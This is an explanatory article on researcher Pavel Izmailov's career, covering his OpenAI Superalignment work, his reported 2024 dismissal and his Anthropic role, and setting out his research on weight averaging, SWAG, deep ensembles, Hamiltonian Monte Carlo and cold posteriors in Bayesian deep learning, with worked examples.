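# Pavel Izmailov on Weak-to-Strong Generalization and Bayesian Deep Learning

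## Izmailov's career and the ideas his work depends on

Pavel Izmailov is a machine-learning researcher with posts at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic. Much of his research concerns generalization, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs or under conditions that its training did not cover. This work, nearly all of it done with coauthors, supports the view that a neural network generalizes better when its predictions average over many trained solutions instead of relying on one. It also supports the view that weak supervision, such as labels from a smaller and less capable model, can bring out capabilities that a stronger model already has.

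### Moscow, Cornell and New York

Izmailov took a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and computer science at Lomonosov Moscow State University, a master's in operations research at Cornell and a doctorate in computer science at NYU, according to his NYU Tandon faculty profile, *Pavel Izmailov*. His earliest papers deal with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Once fitted to data, a Gaussian process gives a prediction for each new input and a measure of its uncertainty. The standard computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight, and the method becomes impractical beyond several thousand examples.

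The usual remedy is to summarize the data with a smaller set of reference points, called inducing inputs. *Faster variational inducing input Gaussian process classification* (Izmailov and Kropotov, 2016) speeds up this approach for classification problems. The leading method had to optimize a number of parameters that grows with the square of the number of reference points. Izmailov and Kropotov replaced parts of the objective with quadratic approximations, so that a formula gives the best values of most parameters directly. Their versions matched or outperformed the older method and had no settings to tune by hand.

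A year later, Izmailov, Novikov and Kropotov (2017) used a far larger set of reference points in *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Billions of Inducing Inputs via Tensor Train Decomposition*, laying them out on a grid. With 20 points along each of 8 input dimensions, the grid has 20⁸ points, or about 25.6 billion, which is too many to store a separate number for each. The tensor-train format avoids this by writing every entry of a large multidimensional table as a product of small matrices, one per dimension. At the matrix size they chose for this grid, about 28,000 stored numbers replace the 25.6 billion. On a dataset of 6 million airline records, the method reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for an earlier method (a figure they took from a published plot). They also reported that in preliminary experiments their method was worse than existing ones at quantifying uncertainty. This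 is a real drawback because the uncertainty estimate is much of the reason to use a Gaussian process.

The code for that paper runs on T3F, a library that Novikov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) present in *Tensor Train decomposition on TensorFlow (T3F)*. They built it so that other researchers would not have to rewrite tensor-train operations from scratch. It added support for graphics processors, for handling many tables at once and for automatic differentiation, which computes how to adjust a model's parameters. Multiplying two matrices in the format took 0.125 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 86 milliseconds in the main alternative library, though T3F was slower on one of the six timed operations when run on a single object.

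By then Izmailov was at Cornell. His doctorate ran from August 2017 to May 2023, according to the CV of his supervisor, Andrew Gordon Wilson. Wilson taught at Cornell until 2019 and then moved to NYU, which presumably explains why Izmailov's doctorate is from NYU. During these years Izmailov turned from Gaussian processes to neural networks. His work from this period includes a paper on stochastic weight averaging, which produces a single network by averaging the weights it passes through late in training, and a study of Bayesian model selection that won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning.

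Near the end of his doctorate, in the abstract of a February 2023 talk titled *Deconstructing models and methods in deep learning*, Izmailov (2023) called deep learning models "brittle". He wrote that they "generalize poorly under minor distribution shifts", meaning small differences between the training data and the data the model is later used on, and that they often fail to represent the uncertainty in their predictions.

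### OpenAI, the Superalignment team and the 2024 dismissal

Izmailov went from NYU to OpenAI in 2023. On July 5 of that year, the company announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set the team the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

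OpenAI formed the team because existing alignment methods depend on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. In its announcement, OpenAI listed several lines of research toward this goal, including using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and studying how models extend human oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise, which it called "generalization".

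Izmailov's work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, fits that second line of research. *Keynote 6*, the notice for a workshop talk (Izmailov, 2025), places this work "on the superalignment team". Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the same team, and OpenAI's announcement credits him by name as a contributor. Neither document describes how the two came to work together. Izmailov also worked on reasoning at OpenAI and contributed to o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

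In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Izmailov and Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Its reporters relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was not clear what information the two had leaked. They described Izmailov as a researcher who worked on reasoning and had "also spent time on the safety team". They described Aschenbrenner, but not Izmailov, as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous autumn.

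Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarized. He said OpenAI had told him that a memo he wrote about its security was a major reason for his firing. He also denied that a document he had shared with outside researchers contained sensitive information. Transformer's summary does not mention Izmailov, so it gives no reason to think that Aschenbrenner's memo, document or motives had anything to do with Izmailov's dismissal. On his home page, Izmailov describes the OpenAI period by its subjects, reasoning and "superintelligent AI alignment", and does not discuss how it ended. The public evidence about his dismissal is therefore limited to a single-source report of an allegation, with no account of what he was supposed to have disclosed.

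Izmailov then joined Anthropic, in May 2024 according to the business directory The Org's *Pavel Izmailov*, and contributed to the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. He became an assistant professor at NYU in autumn 2025 while remaining a researcher at Anthropic, and his website still listed both posts in early 2026. His stated interests have moved toward reasoning and reinforcement learning but still include the older subjects. In the notice for a December 2025 seminar, *Research Questions, Directions and Thoughts in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Izmailov (2025) said he would argue that training large reasoning models still required new methods, and would discuss weak-to-strong generalization for both safety and capabilities. He also told NYU Tandon, his engineering school, that achieving artificial general intelligence "is going to be harder than many people think."

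### Weights, posteriors and the Bayesian model average

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights, which training sets. Large networks have billions of them, but two are enough to show the ideas at issue. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares from distance and time:

fare = w₁ × miles + w₂ × minutes

The training data are two night-time trips, one of 2 miles in 4 minutes for $8 and one of 5 miles in 10 minutes for $20. Training searches for weights with a low loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. Here the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The weights (3, 1) predict $10 and $25, so their loss is 2² + 5² = 29. The weights (4, 0) predict both fares exactly, so their loss is zero. The same is true of (2, 1), (0, 2), and every other pair for which w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, because both trips took exactly two minutes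 per mile. Plotting the loss against the two weights gives a surface, called the loss surface, with a straight valley. All points along the valley floor fit the training data equally well.

Whether the choice matters depends on which trips the model has to price next. For another night-time trip, 3 miles in 6 minutes, every point in the valley predicts $12. If the pricing rule is the same, the model generalizes well wherever in the valley its training stopped. At rush hour the same 3 miles take 20 minutes, and (4, 0) predicts $12, (2, 1) predicts $26 and (0, 2) predicts $40. This is a covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the rule that turns miles and minutes into dollars does not.

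A Bayesian treatment keeps all the candidate weights and assigns each a probability. The prior, p(w), is the probability of a setting w before seeing the data. In a simplified case with only four possible settings, the prior might be 0.4 on (4, 0) and 0.2 on each of (2, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 1). Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these data if those weights were correct, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If real fares differ from the rule by only a few cents, the likelihood of (3, 1) is practically zero, and so is its probability after rescaling. The other three settings fit the data equally well, so their odds relative to one another still come entirely from the prior. The posterior, p(w|D), where D stands for the data, is therefore 0.5 on (4, 0) and 0.25 on each of (2, 1) and (0, 2).

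The Bayesian model average uses these probabilities to combine the candidates' predictions. For an input x and a possible output y it is

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here p(y|x,w) is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the output y. The integral averages this probability over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. For the rush-hour trip, the average gives a probability of 0.5 to a fare of about $12, 0.25 to $26 and 0.25 to $40, with a mean of $22.50. A model that kept only the most probable weights would predict $12, without showing that $40 was a serious possibility.

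Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call this "not a controversial equation", since it follows from the basic rules of probability. They treat ordinary training as a crude approximation that replaces the whole posterior with a spike at the single best setting. This works well when the posterior is concentrated around one setting, or when all the probable settings make the same predictions, as they do for the night-time trips, but poorly when many settings fit the data and disagree elsewhere. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern neural networks usually have many such settings, because people often fit millions of weights to thousands of data points.

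The prior matters more in such models. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this in their opening example by asking which curve to fit to a record of monthly airline passenger numbers: a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial with powers up to 10,000. Most audiences choose one of the simpler curves because they fear the big polynomial will overfit, following noise in the data instead of the underlying pattern. Wilson and Izmailov prefer the big polynomial because it includes the other two as special cases, and some setting of its coefficients will describe the data better than either of them could. But it needs a prior that makes reasonable curves much more probable than wild ones.

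They distinguish a model's support from its inductive biases, which a parameter count does not separate. Support is the range of datasets the model could produce with probability above zero, and inductive biases are how it spreads probability over that range. A straight line has narrow support and cannot represent even a quadratic curve. A very large general-purpose network has wide support, but may spread its probability too evenly to be much use for images. A convolutional network, whose structure suits images, can represent many solutions while still favouring plausible ones. On this view, a model's flexibility is not a problem as long as the prior over its weights translates into sensible beliefs about functions. This is easy to check for the two weights in the taxi example and much harder for a network with millions.

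The integral has the same problem of scale. With four candidate settings, the average takes one line of arithmetic, but no one can add up the predictions of every possible setting of a real network's weights. An ordinary training run produces only one setting, so a practical version of the average has to find others worth including without using too much computation.

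## The case for averaging over many trained solutions

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, usually reach about the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Two copies of ResNet-164, a 164-layer image-recognition network, gave different answers on 20% of the test images. Averaging the predictions of two such copies cut the error rate from 21.5% to 19.0%.

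The argument for averaging starts from results like this one. The training data do not determine which copy is right, so discarding one loses information about where the answer is uncertain. But an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions are averaged, multiplies the computation needed for training and use by the number of networks. Much of Izmailov's work between 2018 and 2020 looks for ways to get the same benefit with less computation.

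### Curves between trained networks

Finding more good solutions with little compute requires some idea of where they lie. Researchers often pictured them as isolated pits in the loss surface. A model with a single weight w shows why. If its loss is (w² − 1)², it has perfect solutions at −1 and +1, but the loss rises to 1 halfway between them, at w = 0. Real networks have the same kind of hump. Garipov and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, another image-recognition network, and found that on the straight line between them, the test error on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 climbed to 90%, which is no better than guessing.

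With one weight there is no way around the hump. With two weights and the loss (w₁² + w₂² − 1)², the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are still perfect solutions with a hump between them, but they now lie on a whole circle of perfect solutions, and a path can go round. Garipov and colleagues showed that large networks have such paths too. In their simplest version, they fix two trained networks as endpoints and join them with two straight segments that meet at a bend, θ. They then train the bend to minimize the average loss along the path,

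ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ_θ(t)) dt

where φ_θ(t) is the setting of the weights at position t on the path and L is the ordinary training loss. Each step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that position, and moves θ to reduce it. In the two-weight example, the straight path has an average loss of 0.53, and a bend at (0, 1.2) lowers it to 0.08. A bend at (0, −1.2) works equally well. Garipov and colleagues likewise found different paths between the same two networks when they changed the random seed.

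For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, both training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the whole path. This property became known as mode connectivity, where a mode is a solution at the bottom of its own region of low loss. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later extended the result from curves to multi-dimensional regions that connect many trained networks.

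The networks along a path also make predictions that differ enough for averaging to help. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of an endpoint and a second network further along the path, the error began to fall at about t = 0.1. By t = 0.4 it was as low as when they averaged the two independently trained endpoints, so a fairly short move away from a trained network is enough to find another worth averaging with it.

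Their practical method, fast geometric ensembling, uses this fact without building a path. It trains one network normally for about 80% of the usual time, then raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in cycles of two to four epochs (passes through the training data). Large steps move the weights somewhere new, small steps bring the error back down, and the method saves a copy of the network when the learning rate is lowest in each cycle. In the time needed to train a single ResNet-164, the resulting ensemble reached 20.2% error on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.5% for the single network.

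The copies saved by fast geometric ensembling are less varied than independent networks, disagreeing on 14.6% of test images instead of 20%. With enough computation for three full training runs on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three independent ResNet-164s had 3.77% error, compared with 3.98% for fast geometric ensembling. The method also doesn't reduce the computation needed to use the ensemble, since every prediction still requires running every saved copy.

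### Stochastic weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights themselves, so only one network has to be run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) present it in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* as a small change to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

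SWA typically starts from a network that has had about three-quarters of its normal training. Ordinary training would now shrink the learning rate so that the weights settle at one point. SWA keeps the rate fairly high, either constant or in cycles that fall steadily and then jump back up, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions. At the end of each epoch or cycle, it adds the current weights w to a running average of the n settings collected so far:

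w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

If a weight is 2 in the first copy and 4 in the second, its average is 3. A value of 6 in the third copy raises the average to (2 × 3 + 6) / 3 = 4. The procedure stores only this average, which does not affect training.

Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs by their mean and spread. Training collects these statistics for the weights it passes through but not for the averaged weights, so SWA makes one more pass over the data at the end to compute them.

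The table gives test accuracy in percent. A "budget" is the number of epochs after which more conventional training stopped helping.

| Dataset and network | Conventional SGD | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets | Fast geometric ensemble, 1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 | 74.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 | 79.84 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 | 82.27 |
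| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 | 93.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 | 95.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 | 96.36 |

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, ten epochs of SWA on already trained networks raised accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97% for a 50-layer ResNet, from 78.31% to 78.94% for a 152-layer ResNet, and from 77.65% to 78.44% for a DenseNet. These comparisons are weaker than the CIFAR ones because the SWA networks were trained for longer than the baselines, and no control received ten more epochs of ordinary SGD.

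The clearest evidence that averaging itself matters comes from a Wide ResNet that Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate. The individual networks saved during training were only about 65% accurate, but their average reached 81.7%, slightly better than conventional training.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, its loss is w², and training keeps jumping between −1 and +1. Both points have a loss of 1, but their average, 0, has the minimum loss. With the earlier loss, (w² − 1)², the same two points have a loss of 0, and their average is at the top of the hump between them. SWA therefore depends on collecting its copies from one stretch of training that stays within a single basin, or region of low loss.

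Within a basin, averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions. Let f(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to some class, and let Δᵢ = wᵢ − w_SWA be the distance of copy i from the average. For small distances,

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w_SWA) + ∇f(w_SWA) · Δᵢ

with an error that shrinks with the square of Δᵢ. The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term cancels when one averages over the copies, and what remains is the prediction of the single averaged network. In a check on CIFAR-100, consecutive copies from fast geometric ensembling gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, whereas the averaged network agreed with the full ensemble on 95.3%.

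### The dispute over flat minima

Izmailov and colleagues also explained SWA's gains geometrically. They argued that ordinary SGD stops near the edge of a broad, flat region of low training loss, and that averaging moves the weights toward its centre. Training loss is often slightly higher there, but the test error surface is shifted slightly relative to the training loss surface, and a central point is less affected by the shift. When they moved away from both solutions in random directions, they had to go further from the SWA solution to raise the error by a given amount. This fits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 proposal that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones.

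The main objection predates SWA. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next layer by ten without changing any output. Take the tiny network

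output = b × max(0, a × x)

trained to output 1 when x is 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same function. But raising b by 0.1 increases the squared error to 0.01 from the first setting and to 1 from the second. The second minimum looks a hundred times sharper in that direction and generalizes identically. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make minima in these networks as sharp as one likes. Under another definition, the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, every minimum is infinitely flat.

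SWA's random-direction test is open to this objection because it uses steps of fixed length in the raw weights. In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018), Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, including Izmailov, conceded that width along random directions is less meaningful, since many directions do not change the network's outputs. They preferred to measure width along lines between successive points of training. Wilson and Izmailov later replied that flat regions help when they contain many different functions. A region made flat by rescaling contains the same function many times over, which adds nothing to a model average. This is a reasonable answer to the rescaling examples, but it changes the claim, because it attributes the benefit mostly to the variety of the solutions rather than to flatness itself.

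Later work has not resolved the problems with the simple claim that flatter solutions generalize better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks and found one setting in which flatness provably implies generalization and others in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. In one of the latter settings, algorithms that seek flat solutions still generalized well, so something other than flatness must have been responsible. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. The measured gains from SWA don't depend on whether flatness explains generalization, and the cancellation argument above explains why SWA resembles an ensemble without needing a definition of flatness.

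### From a training path to a posterior

SWA produces a single network, so it doesn't show how much the predictions of other good solutions would differ. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) recover some of that information from the same training path. Their method, SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), treats the collected weights as rough samples from the posterior and fits a Gaussian to them.

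The centre of the Gaussian is the SWA average. For the spread of each weight, SWAG also keeps a running average of its square. A weight that took the values 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a mean square of 18.67, so its variance is 18.67 − 16 = 2.67. Separate variances miss the way weights move together. In the taxi-fare model, for instance, the fit stays perfect only if w₁ falls by two whenever w₂ rises by one. A full table of such relationships would have trillions of entries for a network with millions of weights, so SWAG stores only the last K deviations from the running average and builds an approximate table from those. Its final covariance is

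Σ = ½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank)

where the first part holds the separate variances and the second the joint movements. To make a prediction, Maddox and colleagues typically drew 30 settings of the weights from this Gaussian, recomputed the batch-normalization statistics for each, and averaged the 30 outputs.

They judged the results mainly by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer, so lower is better. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-164, one SWAG model scored 0.660. An ensemble of three conventionally trained networks scored 0.692, and an ensemble of five scored 0.648 but took five times as much compute to train as one SWAG model. Three SWAG models together scored 0.618. A simpler method, which rescales the confidence of an SWA network using held-out data, often scored close to SWAG but did poorly when the test images came from a different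 dataset.

Maddox and colleagues acknowledged that SWAG probably underestimates uncertainty in most directions, because a training path explores only a few of the directions available to the weights. In *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019) deliberately restricted the Bayesian averaging to a small subspace, and found gains with as few as 5 dimensions in a network of 36 million weights.

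### Deep ensembles and MultiSWAG

SWAG also stays within one basin, and Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that covering several basins matters more than describing one accurately. The Bayesian model average combines predictions, so a second set of weights that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing. When the number of networks is limited, the most useful ones fit the data well but make different predictions on other inputs.

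A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts, which tend to end in different basins. Many researchers treated deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian competitor that outperformed Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argued that they approximate a Bayesian model average, and do so better than many methods called Bayesian. Like a true posterior, a deep ensemble converges on one explanation as data accumulate, because all its members share the same architecture. Wilson and Izmailov also compared methods on a small regression problem where they could compute the correct average almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 independently trained networks came closer to that average than a standard single-basin approximation, which was far too confident in the gaps between data points.

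A deep ensemble weights its members equally and does not try to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov find this acceptable because they regard the task as estimating an integral, for which exact posterior samples are not always the most efficient choice. Whether the result counts as Bayesian is partly a matter of definition, but how close it comes to the true average in large networks is an empirical question that a toy problem cannot settle.

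Their own method, MultiSWAG, fits a separate SWAG Gaussian around each member of a deep ensemble, so it covers several basins and some of the different solutions within each. It takes no more training time than a deep ensemble but runs more networks at test time. On CIFAR-10 images degraded by blur, noise and other corruptions, MultiSWAG gave clearly better probabilities than deep ensembles when the corruption was severe. A lighter version, which keeps only the SWA average from each basin and so takes the same computation to run as a deep ensemble, also did better than deep ensembles.

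Wilson and Izmailov also used MultiSWAG to test the prediction that enlarging a network should not hurt generalization if one averages properly. The prediction assumes that generalization depends on a model's support (what it can represent) and its inductive biases (what it makes likely). Conventional training often shows double descent instead, in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises for a while, and then falls again. They varied the width of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 after shuffling 20% of the labels. Test error rose markedly before falling again under ordinary training. SWAG reduced this bump, and MultiSWAG removed it. The result is consistent with their theory but does not rule out other explanations, since Nakkiran and colleagues had shown that carefully tuned regularization, a penalty on large weights, can also mitigate double descent.

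They used the same distinction to explain a well-known puzzle. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that neural networks can fit images with completely random labels, which seemed to leave their good performance on real labels unexplained. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the effect with a Gaussian process. After fitting random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, it scored 10.4% on test images, which is about chance, but after training on the true labels it scored 54.3%. The model could therefore represent noise and still favour structure. They also estimated the probability that the model gives to a dataset before any training, and found that it fell as they randomized more of the labels. If inductive biases matter this much, learning them would help. Augerino, the method in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020), learns one kind from the training data alone, namely which transformations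 of an input should leave the prediction unchanged.

### What weight averaging became

Weight averaging spread more widely than the Bayesian methods built on it. Athiwaratkun and colleagues adapted it to training with few labels. Their method, fast-SWA, averages several points in each learning-rate cycle and reached 5.0% error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, when the previous best was 6.3%. *Improving Stability in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weight Averaging*, by Nikishin, Izmailov and colleagues, reported higher average rewards in nine of ten Atari and simulated-robot environments, though with only three runs each and large differences between runs.

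Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, extended the idea beyond a single training run by fine-tuning one pretrained image model many times with different settings and averaging the resulting weights. Loss usually rises between the weights of independently trained networks, but fine-tuned models that share a pretrained starting point often lie in the same low-loss basin. Some still do not average well with the rest, so the preferred recipe, a "greedy soup", adds models one at a time from best to worst and keeps each only if it does not lower accuracy on held-out data.

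Among 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, the best scored 80.38% on ImageNet. Averaging the weights of all 72 gave 79.97%, and the greedy soup scored 81.03%. An ordinary ensemble scored slightly higher, 81.19%, but required running every model in it. On five shifted versions of the test, the greedy soup raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 50.8%, a much larger gain than on ImageNet. For a far larger model, the soup reached 90.94%, a record at the time, though only 0.16 points above the best single model.

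Maddox and colleagues reported early results for SWA on small recurrent language models. On the Penn Treebank text collection, SWA reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word) of 56.7, compared with 58.8 for a method that began averaging much earlier in training. Newer work puts more emphasis on speed. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes Latest Weight Averaging, a 2022 method that averages the most recent checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) in a rolling window and significantly speeds up training on vision and language tasks. The paper also suggests that averaging reduces the noise in the weights and so may stand in for lowering the learning rate, which is a simpler explanation than flat minima or Bayesian inference. This would explain much of the jump from 65% to 81.7% in the constant-rate experiment, but it does not fully explain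 the CIFAR results in the table, where SWA beat conventional networks whose learning rates had already been lowered.

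## Where the Bayesian case holds and where it fails

Deep ensembles and SWAG approximate a Bayesian model average that takes too much computation to calculate, so their good results do not show that the average itself would predict well. Some of their success could even come from errors in approximating the posterior. Much of Izmailov's work from 2021 onward tests how well the average itself predicts, and several of the clearest failures of Bayesian averaging come from his own papers.

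### Sampling the posterior directly

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, set aside cost and tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose low points are the most probable settings. Each round gives the ball a random push and follows its motion in many small steps. If f(w) is the logarithm of the posterior density, m the momentum and Δ the step size, one step is

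m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇f(w)

w ← w + Δ m

m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇f(w)

After the last step, the method accepts the new position with a probability that corrects for the error of moving in finite steps. If it runs long enough, it visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

Suppose there is one weight whose posterior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ball swings like a pendulum, and after a quarter of a full swing its position equals its starting momentum. That momentum was drawn at random, so the new weight is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used this quarter-swing rule to set the length of each round in real networks.

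For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, each round took 70,248 steps, each requiring the gradient over the whole training set. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, one sample took about an hour. They ran three chains (separate runs from different random starts) and kept 240 samples from each. The total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, compared with 500 epochs for the conventional network used as a baseline.

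The table gives results in percent. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. "Agreement" is the share of ordinary test images on which a method gives the same label as HMC. SGLD and mean-field variational inference are Bayesian approximations that need less computation than HMC. SGLD is a sampler that estimates the gradient from small batches and skips the accept-or-reject step, while mean-field variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight.

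| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 (one chain against the other two) |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 |

On ordinary test images, HMC was six percentage points more accurate than the single network and about one point more accurate than the deep ensemble. It also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB, where a text network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The choice of prior made little difference. On IMDB, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

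However, the baselines are weaker than those used in normal practice. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation, the random flips and crops usually applied to training images, because it has no clean Bayesian interpretation. Their result is good evidence that averaging beats a single solution when both train on the same unaugmented data, but it isn't evidence that HMC gives the best attainable accuracy. They did not propose HMC as a practical method.

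The agreement figures support Wilson and Izmailov's earlier claim that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods called Bayesian. A NeurIPS 2021 competition that Izmailov helped organize built on this comparison by scoring entries on how closely their predictions matched HMC's.

It is less certain whether HMC found the whole posterior. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of whether separate chains agree, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the released samples and found that the chains differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image. Accuracy varied noticeably less within each chain, which suggests that the chains were exploring different regions.

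### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the posterior predicts badly unless one artificially sharpens it. They raised it to a power,

p_T(w|D) ∝ p(w|D)^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and a lower T makes it "cold". In the taxi-fare example, the posterior gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three settings of the weights. At T = 0.5 these become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and at T = 0.1 the first setting has 99.8% of the probability. Sharpening counts every training example 1/T times, as if the dataset held ten copies of each image at T = 0.1.

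Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20 did worse on CIFAR-10 at temperature T = 1 than a single conventionally trained network, but improved greatly once T fell below 0.1. Setting T to 0.1 counts the data ten times, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. They concluded that something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, and asked what use better approximations of the posterior would be if the posterior itself was poor.

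Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code and lowered the temperature T from 1 to 0.1, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation but fell from 84.3% to 80.8% without it. In their HMC runs on IMDB, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, a group that includes Izmailov, explained why. A sampler with augmentation sees a random variant of each image every time. If there are K variants, t₁(x) to t_K(x), each one counts on average as 1/K of an example, so the likelihood for that image becomes

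∏ⱼ p(y | tⱼ(x))^(1/K)

This is a posterior over the enlarged dataset at a temperature of K, which is too warm. Cooling to T = 1/K cancels the exponent, but it can overcorrect. If all K variants were identical, they would hold no more information than one image, and cooling would count that image K times.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a problem that does not depend on augmentation. The standard likelihood for classification has no parameter for how often the labels are wrong. With 100 classes and a uniform prior over class probabilities, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101, or about 2%. CIFAR labels are almost all correct, so a model should be far more confident about its training images. A temperature of 0.01 raises the figure to 50.5%. A prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever the predicted class, has the same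 effect. With an approximate version of that prior, their network did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 as at any lower temperature.

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) showed that the approximation also changes the likelihood, so it does not prove that a better prior is enough. The exact prior fails because its density grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero. They capped the density to produce a valid prior called DirClip. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, DirClip raised a ResNet-20's test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to a cold posterior's result. But the strongest versions worked only when sampling began from a network that already fitted every training image. They acknowledge that cold posteriors remain much easier to sample.

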